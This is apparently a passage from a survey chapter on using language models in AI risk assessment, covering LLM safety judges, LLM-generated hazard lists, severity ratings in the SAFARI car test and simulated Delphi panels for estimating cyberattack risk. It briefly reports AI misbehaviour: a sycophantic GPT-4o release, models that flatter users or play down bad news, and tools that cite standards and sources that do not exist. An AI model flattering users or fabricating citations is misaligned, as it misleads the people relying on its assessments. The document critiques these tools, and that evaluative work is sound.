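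In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had three leading models of 2025 answer questions about health and money, and an LLM judge score each answer for safety from 1 to 7. The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") when the judge had no information about the user, but the same answers averaged about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable. Standard advice on getting in shape for a big event, for example, suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Adding up to five facts about the user to the models' prompt improved the answers for highly vulnerable users, but only to an average of almost 4.

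Those users were invented, but *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used real chat histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An LLM judge scored the answers in 5,657 health conversations twice, once in isolation and once with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk in isolation were rated high-risk with the profile. Fitness advice changed most, with its high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the country. For example, advice to lift heavy weights can be dangerous for a user who has recently had surgery.

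Neither study checked its judge's scores against those of clinicians, and a judge given details of someone's illnesses might score any answer lower. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kempermann and colleagues' judge gave slightly higher scores when told that the user was not very vulnerable. The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures. The "quarter" applies only to users who had revealed something about their health or circumstances, and their conversations were already riskier than average.

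These findings extend Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion to medical advice, which their essay leaves aside, but they also weaken one of its premises, that a model lacks the context it needs to make a safe decision. In the risky ChatGPT conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually mentioned the relevant condition, either in that conversation or in an earlier one that ChatGPT may not always have had access to. Khosravi and colleagues gave models a patient's profile and asked whether a prescription was safe. Removing the profile hardly changed the accuracy of models without special training. But models that the researchers then trained with profiles were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than models trained the same way without them. So a deployer can choose which facts a model receives, but the model's training affects whether it uses them.

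### Who tests for what

The hospital group could test its model thoroughly on incident reports and learn nothing about whether the same model can help someone make a biological weapon. A test of the intended task doesn't measure abilities outside it, and the worst harms may come from uses that nobody would put in a use statement. Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argued in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images. They also want testers to probe new models for early warning of what attackers will be able to do.

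Usually, the developer assesses the model's general capabilities, and the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, assesses that use. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes three common methods for the developer's part. The simplest compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. Another tests for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence experts think holds attackers back. The most demanding has novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and measures how much more often those with the model succeed. Few hospitals could run such an experiment, so it makes sense for the developer to do this once for everybody.

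However, the two halves together don't make a complete assessment. The developer's capability assessments concentrate on extreme harms, such as weapons and major cyberattacks. They leave out milder faults, such as a tendency to flatter users or play down bad news, and most deployers don't think to test for these because they are so general. Developers may test for such faults separately, but they can miss them, as OpenAI did when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o.

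The developer's results are also hard for a deployer to use. McDermid and colleagues explain that a safety engineer wants to know the specific ways a component can fail, while AI researchers describe failures more generally, for instance by saying that a model may do worse on data unlike its training data. For a self-driving car, someone has to turn that description into questions such as whether road signs differ between France and Germany. McDermid and colleagues leave the problem of how to do this systematically to future research. A hospital has the same difficulty when it reads how often testers got past a model's safeguards, because that rate does not measure how often the model will misgrade a pump incident.

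The finished product may also keep abilities outside the task. Suppose someone types a request for treatment advice into an incident report. The developer may have relied on the hospital to block such requests, and the hospital may have relied on the model to refuse them. If the model did answer, the closed labels would keep out most of the answer, but some of it could appear in the summary.

Often there is no separate deployer. Someone who asks a general chatbot whether to take a drug has no use statement, and nobody has tested the model for that person's circumstances. Newer models did not reliably solve this problem in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data. The share of high-risk health conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 in only two. Delegates at the MHRA workshop recommended that unregulated LLMs stop giving medical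 advice. This would prevent some harm, but it would also take away a source of advice from people who cannot easily see a doctor.

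## Listing hazards and rating their severity with a language model

Once the hospital group has written its use statement, it has to work out what could go wrong with the system described. Staff could do this themselves in a meeting, or they could give the statement to a language model and ask it to list hazards and rate their severity. They would have a long, well-written list in a few minutes, but they would need much longer to find out what it had missed and whether its severity ratings were right.

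### From a use statement to a list of candidates

A full procedure has five steps:

1. The assessor gives the model the use statement and a risk taxonomy, which is a ready-made list of kinds of risk.
2. The model turns each kind of risk into candidate hazards for this particular use.
3. The model or a search program attaches evidence to each candidate.
4. A person or a program removes the candidates that do not apply.
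5. The model rates the severity of the rest.

For the hospital group, a taxonomy entry such as "unequal performance across groups" might become "the model gives lower grades to reports by nurses who write in broken English". The taxonomy keeps the model from listing only hazards on a few familiar themes, but the model may miss a hazard that fits none of the entries.

*GUARD-D-LLM* (Narayanan and Vishwakarma, 2024) describes an early tool for assessing the risks of applications built on LLMs. (This is not the Narayanan who wrote with Kapoor.) The user enters a short description of the application and fills in a table about its data, model, users and monitoring. Thirty agents, which are language models with specialised instructions, look for risks from a taxonomy of 30 broad risks. Another agent searches the web for known failures of the software and datasets involved. The agents rate the severity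 and likelihood of what they find. The tool then drops the low-rated risks, ranks the others, suggests countermeasures and writes a report.

Narayanan and Vishwakarma did not measure the tool's accuracy. They expected it to raise false alarms and miss real risks, and they noted that it cannot tell whether a countermeasure works. The tool also deletes low-rated risks before anyone sees the list, so a hazard wrongly rated as low never reaches a reviewer. It would be safer to move low-rated risks to a second list that somebody can skim.

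A newer tool does more to prevent gaps. It automates STPA, a method of hazard analysis that looks for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. The analyst lists everyone and everything that controls the system, and the actions each can take. For each action, the analyst asks what would happen if nobody took it, if someone took it when they shouldn't, if it came too early or too late, or if it stopped too soon or went on too long.

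In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and question. The language model must fill each slot with a hazard or explain why none applies. Five controllers with four actions each and four questions per action would give 80 slots. In tests with models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system.

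The slots guarantee that the model covers every combination, but only for the controllers it has named. If it leaves out the pharmacist who sets a pump's dose limits, the program creates no slots for the pharmacist.

Tetteh and colleagues also report that such tools typically cite safety standards that do not exist, write requirements too vague to test ("the system should be safe") and keep no record of which prompt and model version produced a result. To merge lists from two models, an earlier version of their own tool compared item identifiers, and it reported total disagreement when the models had merely used different names for the same controllers. Matching items by shared words worked better, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a method that compared meanings. The hospital group avoids this problem when it names hazards in incident reports, because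 its model has to choose from 40 fixed labels.

A well-written hazard description can look as if somebody has already checked it. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a paper on medical devices, therefore recommends treating everything a model writes as a candidate until an expert has inspected the source behind it. It aims to improve coverage and show reviewers what remains uncertain.

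### Evidence from past incidents

Past failures of similar systems are one source of evidence. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, compared descriptions of new AI products with 2,034 recorded incidents. Their tool scores how relevant each incident is to a product:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature, such as the type of technology, the industry or the group of users, and 0 otherwise. "Similarity" measures how alike the two descriptions are. Training sets the weights β and the constant b, and the function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The user sees the five incidents with the highest scores, and a language model explains how something similar might happen with the new product.

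An LLM judge preferred these recommendations to those of a generic baseline in 86.2% of comparisons, but the tool had learned its weights from GPT-4o's relevance ratings, so this figure may partly measure how far language models agree with one another. The 21 people who tried the tool pointed out considerations that the eight features left out, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. For example, an incident at a hospital where a second nurse checks every dose has different implications for a hospital without that check. Tang and colleagues turned these considerations into 13 more features.

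### LITMUS, step by step

LITMUS, which Tirupathi and colleagues built at IBM, searches the web for evidence instead. It takes risks from a taxonomy of 24 kinds in the MIT AI Risk Repository and checks them one at a time against a description of the intended use.

LITMUS first combines the risk and the use into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in in-car voice commands". A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then splits the claim into smaller ones about parts of the use. It produced two for the voice commands, one about the commands in general and one about the software that interprets what the driver means. For each smaller claim, LITMUS searches the web, classifies every passage it finds as supporting or refuting the claim, and uses these classifications to calculate the probability that the claim is true. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, LITMUS concludes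 that the risk applies. For the voice commands, it found 14 passages in all and judged that both smaller claims had support. Checking one risk took two to three minutes on a laptop, so checking all 24 for one use would take about an hour.

The probability in LITMUS's output measures confidence that the text supports the claim. LITMUS does not estimate how likely or severe a harm is. Tirupathi and colleagues give the example of a system that analyses data to manage a fleet of vehicles. LITMUS gave the risk "exposure to toxic content" a probability of 0.98 because it had found a passage saying that AI training data from public websites is likely to contain toxic content. It is easy to misread this as a 98% chance that a fleet manager will see toxic content.

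Tirupathi and colleagues tested LITMUS on cases with known answers. The positive cases were 200 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. A language model rewrote each entry as a general description of the system, as if the incident had not happened yet. No database lists risks that do not apply, so they used ChatGPT to generate 120 negative cases, five for each kind of risk. For example, one case paired environmental harm with an offline spell-checker.

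Tirupathi and colleagues worded each claim in two ways, "X is a risk associated with Y" and "X is not a risk associated with Y". For comparison, they gave the same claims to a plain language model, GPT-OSS-120B. A false alarm here means finding a risk in one of the 120 negative cases.

| Wording | System | False alarms (of 120) | Missed risks (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is a risk" | Plain model | 32 | 1 |
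| "is a risk" | LITMUS | 33 | 4 |
| "is not a risk" | Plain model | 55 | 0 |
| "is not a risk" | LITMUS | 11 | 23 |

With the positive wording, searching for evidence made almost no difference to the number of errors, but with the negative wording the two systems performed differently. Under the negative wording, the plain model missed no risks, but it found one in nearly half of the cases invented to have none. A system that finds risks almost everywhere will rarely miss one, but somebody has to read everything it flags.

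The wording greatly changed the kind of error LITMUS made, although its F1 score was 0.91 both times and Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that it is not sensitive to the wording. The share of real risks it missed rose from 2% with the first wording to 11.5% with the second, while its false alarms fell by two thirds. An assessor who cares more about missed hazards than about false alarms would find the first wording much better. Tirupathi and colleagues also report an accuracy of 94% for LITMUS with the negative wording, but the counts in the table give 89%.

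The test has other limits. LITMUS ran on a different language model from the plain model, so the search for evidence may not be the only cause of the gap between them. The incidents came from a public database, and a web search may find news coverage of the incident that the description was meant to hide. Each question covered only one risk, so the test did not measure whether LITMUS would list every risk for any of the 200 systems.

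The benefit of searching for evidence is clearer in the citations. Tirupathi and colleagues checked 75 sources that the plain model had cited and found that only a third had the title of a real publication and only 14 were correct in every detail. LITMUS takes its sources from search results, so they exist, but it does not check how trustworthy they are.

A source that exists can still be irrelevant to the claim. Three experts reviewed 50 of the claim-passage pairs LITMUS had made. Where most of them agreed, LITMUS gave the same answer 81% of the time on relevance and 86% of the time on whether the passage supported or contradicted the claim. The experts found these questions hard too, and on average two of them agreed on relevance in only 67% of cases.

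### The house-price case

One recorded risk that LITMUS missed was a lack of capability or robustness in a system for forecasting house prices. It came from a real incident in which the American property company Zillow closed Zillow Offers, its business of buying homes to resell, because its price predictions were inaccurate. LITMUS found papers reporting that machine learning can predict house prices very accurately, and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk.

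The papers may all be correct, but they don't rule out failure, which a risk assessment has to consider. A model can predict prices well on a study's data and still lose a company a great deal of money when the market changes. Researchers publish successes more readily than failures, so a search for evidence about almost any technology will find papers showing that it can work.

LITMUS has a related problem when it finds no useful evidence. For each smaller claim, the method it builds on allows three outcomes: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. LITMUS combines the last two under "contradicting". A new hazard that nobody has written about therefore gets the same verdict as one that researchers have studied and ruled out. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to treat such cases as gaps in the evidence. For example, risks from several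 AI systems interacting received little support because little has been written about them.

Suppose the hospital group's model gives lower grades to night-shift reports because tired staff write shorter ones. Probably nobody has published a study of this, so LITMUS would find little evidence, and an assessor who read a "contradicting" verdict as "safe" would cross the hazard off. Keeping "no evidence found" as a separate verdict, and sending those hazards to a person, would prevent this mistake with little extra work.

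### How many of the hazards are real?

Morozumi and Hayashi (2025), in *From Output to Process*, compared hazards listed by language models with what had actually gone wrong. They used CrossConnect, an AI system that had paired up 28 participants in a project run with a Japanese television broadcaster. They gave 23 language models the same description of the system and asked each model three times for 25 possible incidents. An expert then compared all 1,725 scenarios with the project's records of the system's problems. The hit rate is the share of a model's scenarios that matched a documented incident.

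Llama 4 Maverick Turbo had the highest hit rate, 58.2%, and o4-mini the lowest, 9.3%. Well-known models varied widely, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 48.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 44.0% and GPT-4o at 16.0%. The expert judged about half of o4-mini's scenarios unusable because they contradicted the description, were too vague or had little to do with the system. These models are now old, so the ranking can't guide a choice of model today, but the gap is large enough to justify testing a model on this task before relying on it.

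Varied vocabulary and complex sentences did not predict a high hit rate. Morozumi and Hayashi report that the use of technical terms did not predict one either, but the averages they print for the 23 models give a correlation of about 0.6 between the two. They counted terms from a list of 45 keywords related to the system, so the correlation may only reflect that models that kept to the subject did better.

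The hit rate does not measure how complete a list is. One of the real incidents was a bug that left some participants without a partner in one round. A model that described this bug in 25 different ways would have a hit rate of 100% despite finding only one incident. To measure completeness, an assessor needs the share of documented incidents that appear in the list. Naming a serious hazard that happened not to occur during the project also lowers the hit rate, although a risk assessment should include such hazards.

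Some of the ratings were debatable. The expert rejected a scenario in which an intruder broke into the developer's home Wi-Fi, because it was a generic security risk. Yet the paper praises another model for mentioning malware on the developer's home computer, because the description said that the developer worked from home. The same expert rated a tenth of the scenarios again three months later and made almost identical decisions, but a second expert might have decided differently.

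Morozumi and Hayashi attribute the differences to how the models reason. They think the best models first break a system down into its parts, while the others start from general categories of risk or from loose brainstorming. This is plausible, but they had reasoning logs for only eight models and classified the other fifteen from the scenarios themselves. The classes also fit the results poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 came third although they classed it as starting from general categories, and Llama 4 Maverick came fourteenth although they classed it as breaking the system down.

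### What experts wanted from a generated assessment

In interviews for the forestry study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, 12 safety and security experts judged a complete assessment written by Llama 2 7B. This small model from 2023 had access to 33 documents about the project, its standards and known attack techniques. None of the experts found the assessment trustworthy. Eight thought parts of it were inaccurate, and nine noticed missing information, such as a description of the system. The figures for damage and risk level looked arbitrary to the experts, and often came with no explanation or one that made no sense.

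Even so, ten of the 12 said they would use the tool to support their work. Nine liked the idea of having it criticise an assessment people had already written. One expert saw an advantage in its generic suggestions, because specialists can concentrate on unusual threats and overlook the obvious ones.

Using the model as a critic makes sense even if it is not very good. When experts write their own list first, a bad suggestion takes them only a minute to read, and their list may still include hazards that the model misses. If the model writes the first draft, the experts can miss the hazards it leaves out, especially as reviewers tend to rely too much on a finished document. The experts' complaints about accuracy may no longer apply, because they came from short sessions with a model that is very weak by today's standards, but the argument for having people write the first list applies to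 newer models too.

### Rating severity: the SAFARI test

An assessor can check a proposed hazard by asking whether it could happen, but a severity rating is harder to check because it depends on a scale that a profession has agreed on and learned to apply. SAFARI, the car safety test by Wu and colleagues, contains 3,000 cases from real car projects, 1,000 of which were used to score the nine models. The cases all involve unintended acceleration, but they differ in road, weather, speed, visibility and who is nearby.

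Under the car industry's standard, engineers rate each hazardous situation for severity (0 to 3), exposure (0 to 4) and controllability (0 to 3). Exposure measures how often a car is in that situation, and a higher controllability rating means the people involved are less able to avoid harm. A lookup table converts the three ratings into an integrity level, which determines how strict the safety measures must be. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. QM, which is below A, is for hazards that need only ordinary quality management.

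The level in the table can be found by adding the three ratings. If none of them is 0, a total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, and anything lower gives QM. In one SAFARI case, a car is slowing down at a junction at 40 km/h while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 1, since the driver has room to react, which gives a total of 8 and level B. A model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but rated controllability 3, which raised the total to 10 and the level to D. This error was on the cautious side and would have cost the carmaker money. An equally large error in the other direction could leave a dangerous function without the protection it needs.

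Most cases in a set like this have a low level, so accuracy can be misleading. Wu and colleagues therefore also used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each level, in which a rare level counts as much as a common one. If 70 of 100 cases are QM, 15 are A, 10 are B and 5 are C, a model that always answers QM is right 70% of the time. Its macro-F1 is only 0.21, because its F1 score is 0.82 for QM and 0 for each of the other levels.

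GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for the integrity level in SAFARI, at 0.261. For comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On severity alone, they scored higher than 12. Two engineers who reviewed each case independently agreed about 90% of the time before they discussed their differences, so the task is not hopelessly subjective.

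The models wrote plausible hazard descriptions and nearly always named the right people at risk. But no model scored above 0.2 out of 1 for capturing the chain of events in the particular situation. In one example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerated on a straight road and hit the vehicle in front, leaving out the slope and the distance, which both affect whether a driver can stop in time. The scenario summary printed with this example doesn't mention a slope either, so some low scores may reflect details that the models never received.

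These scores come from an LLM judge, Qwen3.6-Max, which compared each description with the engineers' version. On the sample of 180 outputs, it ranked the answers in nearly the same order as certified safety engineers did, with a rank correlation (1 means identical order) between 0.81 and 0.95 depending on the criterion. The correlation was lowest for the chain of events. Because two of the tested models are from the judge's family, Wu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 grade those models' answers, and it agreed with the engineers about as well. A judge can have a high rank correlation and still be consistently too harsh, which is one of several errors that LLM judges make.

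### When written reasoning makes ratings worse

When the models wrote out their reasoning, the share of wrong QM ratings rose from 14.9% to 41.0% overall. Among level C cases, the most serious in the set, it rose slightly more, from 10.8% to 39.2%. In a real project, nearly two in five of these hazards would have received no special safety measures.

Someone who looked only at accuracy could easily have chosen the worse prompt. Written reasoning raised accuracy for at least six of the nine models, including Qwen3.5-122B, where it rose from 23.7% to 53.3%. QM is the most common answer in SAFARI, so a model that gives it more often will be right more often, but will also miss more of the dangerous cases. Accuracy would mislead the hospital group in the same way, because so few of its reports deserve the top grade.

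Wu and colleagues found that the models were worst at judging controllability, and that written reasoning made those ratings even worse. They do not establish why. Reasoning at length about what a driver could do may lead a model to overestimate the driver's ability to cope, but this is only a guess. Written reasoning did improve one result, the estimates of how quickly a car must respond to a fault.

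SAFARI covers only one malfunction in one industry, and developers have released stronger models since. An assessor should not assume that a current model would score 0.261, or that written reasoning would worsen its performance. The assessor can quickly test both assumptions on a few hundred cases that experts have already rated.

Models seem to be better at ranking hazards by severity than at assigning them to official classes, which requires knowing where a profession draws the line between one class and the next. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety test for robots and similar systems, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each rate the severity of hazards from 1 to 10. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94. People compared 30 pairs of hazards and agreed with the models about which was worse in 28 of them. However, the comparisons were easier because the two hazards in each pair came from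 different severity levels, and the two models may agree with each other only because they share a mistake.

An assessor can have the model sort the hazards by severity, then have experts read down the list and decide where each class begins. When a standard breaks severity into factors, as the car industry's does, it also helps to have the model rate each factor and let an ordinary program look up the class. A reviewer can then see, for example, that the model misjudged controllability, which would be hard to tell from the class "D" alone.

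### Checks a user can run

An organisation can test its own hazard-listing pipeline without a research team, most directly by checking it against known incidents. The hospital group could describe its wards as they were two years ago, ask the model for hazards, and count how many of the incidents since then involve a hazard on the list. It should count each incident once, however many times the list mentions it. Its own unpublished incidents make the best test, because famous ones may be in the model's training data. Since lists vary from run to run, the group should repeat the test a few times.

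Incident records also have gaps. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) draws on reports that aviation staff file voluntarily, and notes that these favour events that people noticed and survived, so catastrophes are under-represented. A model that finds every known incident has passed a useful test, but it may still miss the worst thing that could happen. Its list can also be compared with expert judgement. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) treats expert judgement and incident records as independent signals, and checks a well-known list of security risks, ranked by expert votes, against public incident records.

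Negative controls are hazards that do not apply, mixed in with those that do. They reveal a model that agrees with everything, as the plain model nearly did with the negative wording in the LITMUS test. Absurd controls, such as a spell-checker that harms the environment, are too easy to reject. Hazards that would apply if one line of the use statement were different are better. For the hospital group, "The model changes a patient's record" would be a good control, because its model has no tools. "The model underrates incidents on maternity wards" would be a bad one even though the use statement excludes those wards, because somebody might file a maternity report under the wrong ward. A person who knows the system should confirm before the test that none of the controls apply.

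The third check is to reword the claims. The group asks whether each hazard applies, asks again whether it does not apply, and looks at the answers that conflict. It then needs a rule for which of the disputed hazards to keep. If Tirupathi and colleagues had kept every risk that LITMUS found under either wording, they would have missed at most 4 of the 200 real risks and raised between 33 and 44 false alarms. Keeping only the risks found under both wordings would have cut the false alarms to 11 or fewer, but missed between 23 and 27 real risks. The first rule is better for a list that people will review anyway, because they can cross out a false alarm but may never think of a hazard that the list leaves out.

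The group could also test the severity ratings by rewording the prompt. It could take 100 past incidents that its investigators consider serious, have the model rate them using two or three versions of the prompt, and count how many get the lowest grade under each version.

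## Estimating probabilities with language models

To decide how much to spend on preventing an incident, the hospital group needs to know how likely it is as well as how severe it would be. The safety team can estimate the likelihood of mistyped pump rates by counting past reports. It can't do that for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand money, because the group has never had one. Data from other hospitals help only partly, because criminals do not publish their failed attempts, victims often keep quiet about successful ones, and methods of attack and defence change from year to year.

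Some quantities would remain uncertain even with perfect records. One example is the probability that attackers with a certain level of skill get past a certain defence. If one such attack succeeds, that probability might have been 10% or 90%.

Assessors fill these gaps with expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which researchers at the American institute RAND developed in the 1950s. Several experts read the same briefing, and each writes down an estimate and reasons without consulting the others. A facilitator shares an anonymous summary of the estimates and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. The process repeats until the answers settle. Because the answers are anonymous, a famous or forceful expert has less influence than in a meeting.

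A typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). An assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, took several hundred experts several years. Few hospitals could pay for anything similar, or for a second study when the first goes out of date.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing the risks of AI, uses expert elicitation to estimate how much AI helps criminals and other attackers. Its procedure, which Murray and colleagues describe, has six steps:

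1. Choose a set of scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who do not use AI, mostly from past data.
4. Choose an indicator of what an AI model can do, usually a benchmark.
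5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had a model with a given benchmark result.
6. Combine the estimates into a yearly risk.

In the fifth step, the experts take one benchmark task and imagine a model that can reliably do that task but nothing harder. They then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to write working malware. Their answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty form a curve relating benchmark results to risk, which SaferAI can use to estimate the risk from a new model without consulting the experts again. For each estimate, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

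The procedure takes a lot of work. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For just one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers relied on language models.

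### How errors multiply

Suppose criminals make 12 serious attempts a year to lock the hospital group's computers. Each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack costs £400,000. The expected loss is 12 × 0.05 × £400,000, or £240,000 a year.

If the true figures are 24 attempts and a 10% chance, the expected loss is £960,000. Each estimate was then wrong by a factor of two, and the result by a factor of four. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, since 24 attempts with a 2.5% chance give £240,000 again, but the group cannot tell whether this has happened.

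The 5% is usually calculated by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. The attackers might have a 50% chance of getting into the network, a 40% chance of then spreading through it, and a 25% chance of then locking enough computers to do serious harm, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If attackers have two independent ways to complete a step, with chances of success p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If a deceptive email and a software flaw each have a 30% chance of working, the combined chance is 51%.

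SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation to reflect the experts' uncertainty in the result. A computer picks a random value for each quantity, giving more weight to values the experts thought more likely. It then multiplies the values and records the answer. Repeating this thousands of times produces a range of answers.

Suppose the hospital group is 90% sure that each of its three figures is within a factor of two of the truth. If the errors are unrelated and follow log-normal distributions, in which half the best guess is as likely as double, 90% of the simulated losses fall between about £72,000 and £797,000. The average is about £313,000, more than the original £240,000, because doubling a loss adds more than halving it takes away.

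The range depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. A new AI tool that makes attacks easier to launch probably also makes them more likely to succeed. If all three errors always went in the same direction and by the same factor, the range would widen to between £30,000 and £1.92 million. SaferAI partly accounts for this by taking all the values in one repetition from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's figures together. But its models leave out the possibility that a higher chance of success attracts more attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that few modellers estimate such links directly because the number of possible links grows quickly. Five quantities have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten have 45.

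A simulation also can't correct ranges that were too narrow when they were entered. Murray and colleagues concede that their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, not about rare, enormous ones, and that the result is probably too low wherever a few disasters account for most of the harm. They recommend modelling such disasters separately.

### Scalable Delphi

In Scalable Delphi, language models play both the experts and the facilitator. Lorenz and Fritz first write a persona for each simulated expert, which briefly describes the expert's job, background and way of thinking. Their cybersecurity panel has five experts: a defender who watches for intrusions, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. All five can run on the same language model.

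In the first round, each simulated expert receives the question and the evidence, and gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another copy of the model, the mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values without identifying which expert gave them. Each expert then revises or confirms its estimate. An ordinary program combines the final answers, using the mean for most single values and the median where a few answers are extreme.

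Such a panel is meant to estimate quantities whose true values are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested it on similar quantities with known values. They used three benchmarks on which researchers had measured how often AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's result, gave the panel the other results and a description of each agent, and asked it to estimate the missing one.

With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two leading models tested, the panel's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the measured results. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. Two open models did about as well, but a third, Llama 4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on one benchmark.

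The correlations of 0.97 and 0.95 on BountyBench, one of the three benchmarks, are less impressive than they look. The agents were good at repairing software flaws and very bad at finding them, so guessing the average for each type of task would already give a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

Lorenz and Fritz then removed the names of the agents and benchmarks and left only the numbers. The correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, and to −0.22 and −0.40 on the other two. Guessing should give slightly negative values, because when the hidden result is high, the remaining ones average a little lower, and so a guess near their average is lower too. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark made little difference.

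So the panel relied on the model's information about particular AI agents. Lorenz and Fritz largely ruled out simple recall of the results. When they asked for the results of one benchmark without supplying results from any others, the errors were about three to four times as large. The panel was also nearly as accurate on results published after the models' training data ended.

The test is still easier than a real risk assessment because the panel can estimate a known agent's hidden score by interpolating between the known scores of some twenty others. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than all the rest, so the panel had to extrapolate. In a real assessment, nobody can give the panel twenty similar hospitals with known probabilities of a successful attack. The test also used only the first round, so it doesn't show whether the mediator and the revisions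 make estimates more accurate.

The plausible ranges did worse than the estimates, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals, but a simulation needs ranges as inputs. If the hospital group entered these as 90% ranges, its final range would probably be too narrow.

### Forecasting real events

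Newer systems have a better record on a different test, forecasting real events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several AI systems now match superforecasters, people whose predictions have been exceptionally accurate. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes the fair point that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems have been improving against a fixed standard.

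Either way, this is good evidence that language models can give sensible probabilities for questions whose answers will soon be known. It is weaker evidence that they can estimate the quantities in a risk model. When an election forecast is wrong, the forecaster finds out, as does anyone choosing between forecasting systems. But there may never be a result that could correct an estimate of how often a hypothetical attacker would succeed.

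### Simulated and human experts

An alternative is to compare a simulated panel with a human one, although the humans may be wrong too. Murray and colleagues did this for the ransomware attack on a small company, using five simulated experts based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the size of the ransom, were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

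Close agreement on probabilities is also easier to reach. Both groups started from the same baseline figure, and no probability can go above 100%.

The simulated experts' answers were also sometimes inconsistent. The prompt specified that the attackers' AI could do every task up to and including the one described, so a harder task should never have led to a lower estimate, but for some quantities it did. The model may have been responding to how relevant the task seemed instead of how hard it was, or SaferAI may have put the tasks in the wrong order. The human experts had the advantage of seeing all the tasks together, so they could make their estimates rise with difficulty. Even so, one gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every task.

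In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the AI of 2025 made attacks less harmful overall. One reason, which the simulated experts gave in their rationales, was that an unreliable tool can mislead a skilled attacker. The other was an artefact of the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. In the hospital example, narrowing the ranges would lower the average loss from £313,000 towards £240,000 even if the best guesses stayed the same, so the risk would appear to have fallen. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

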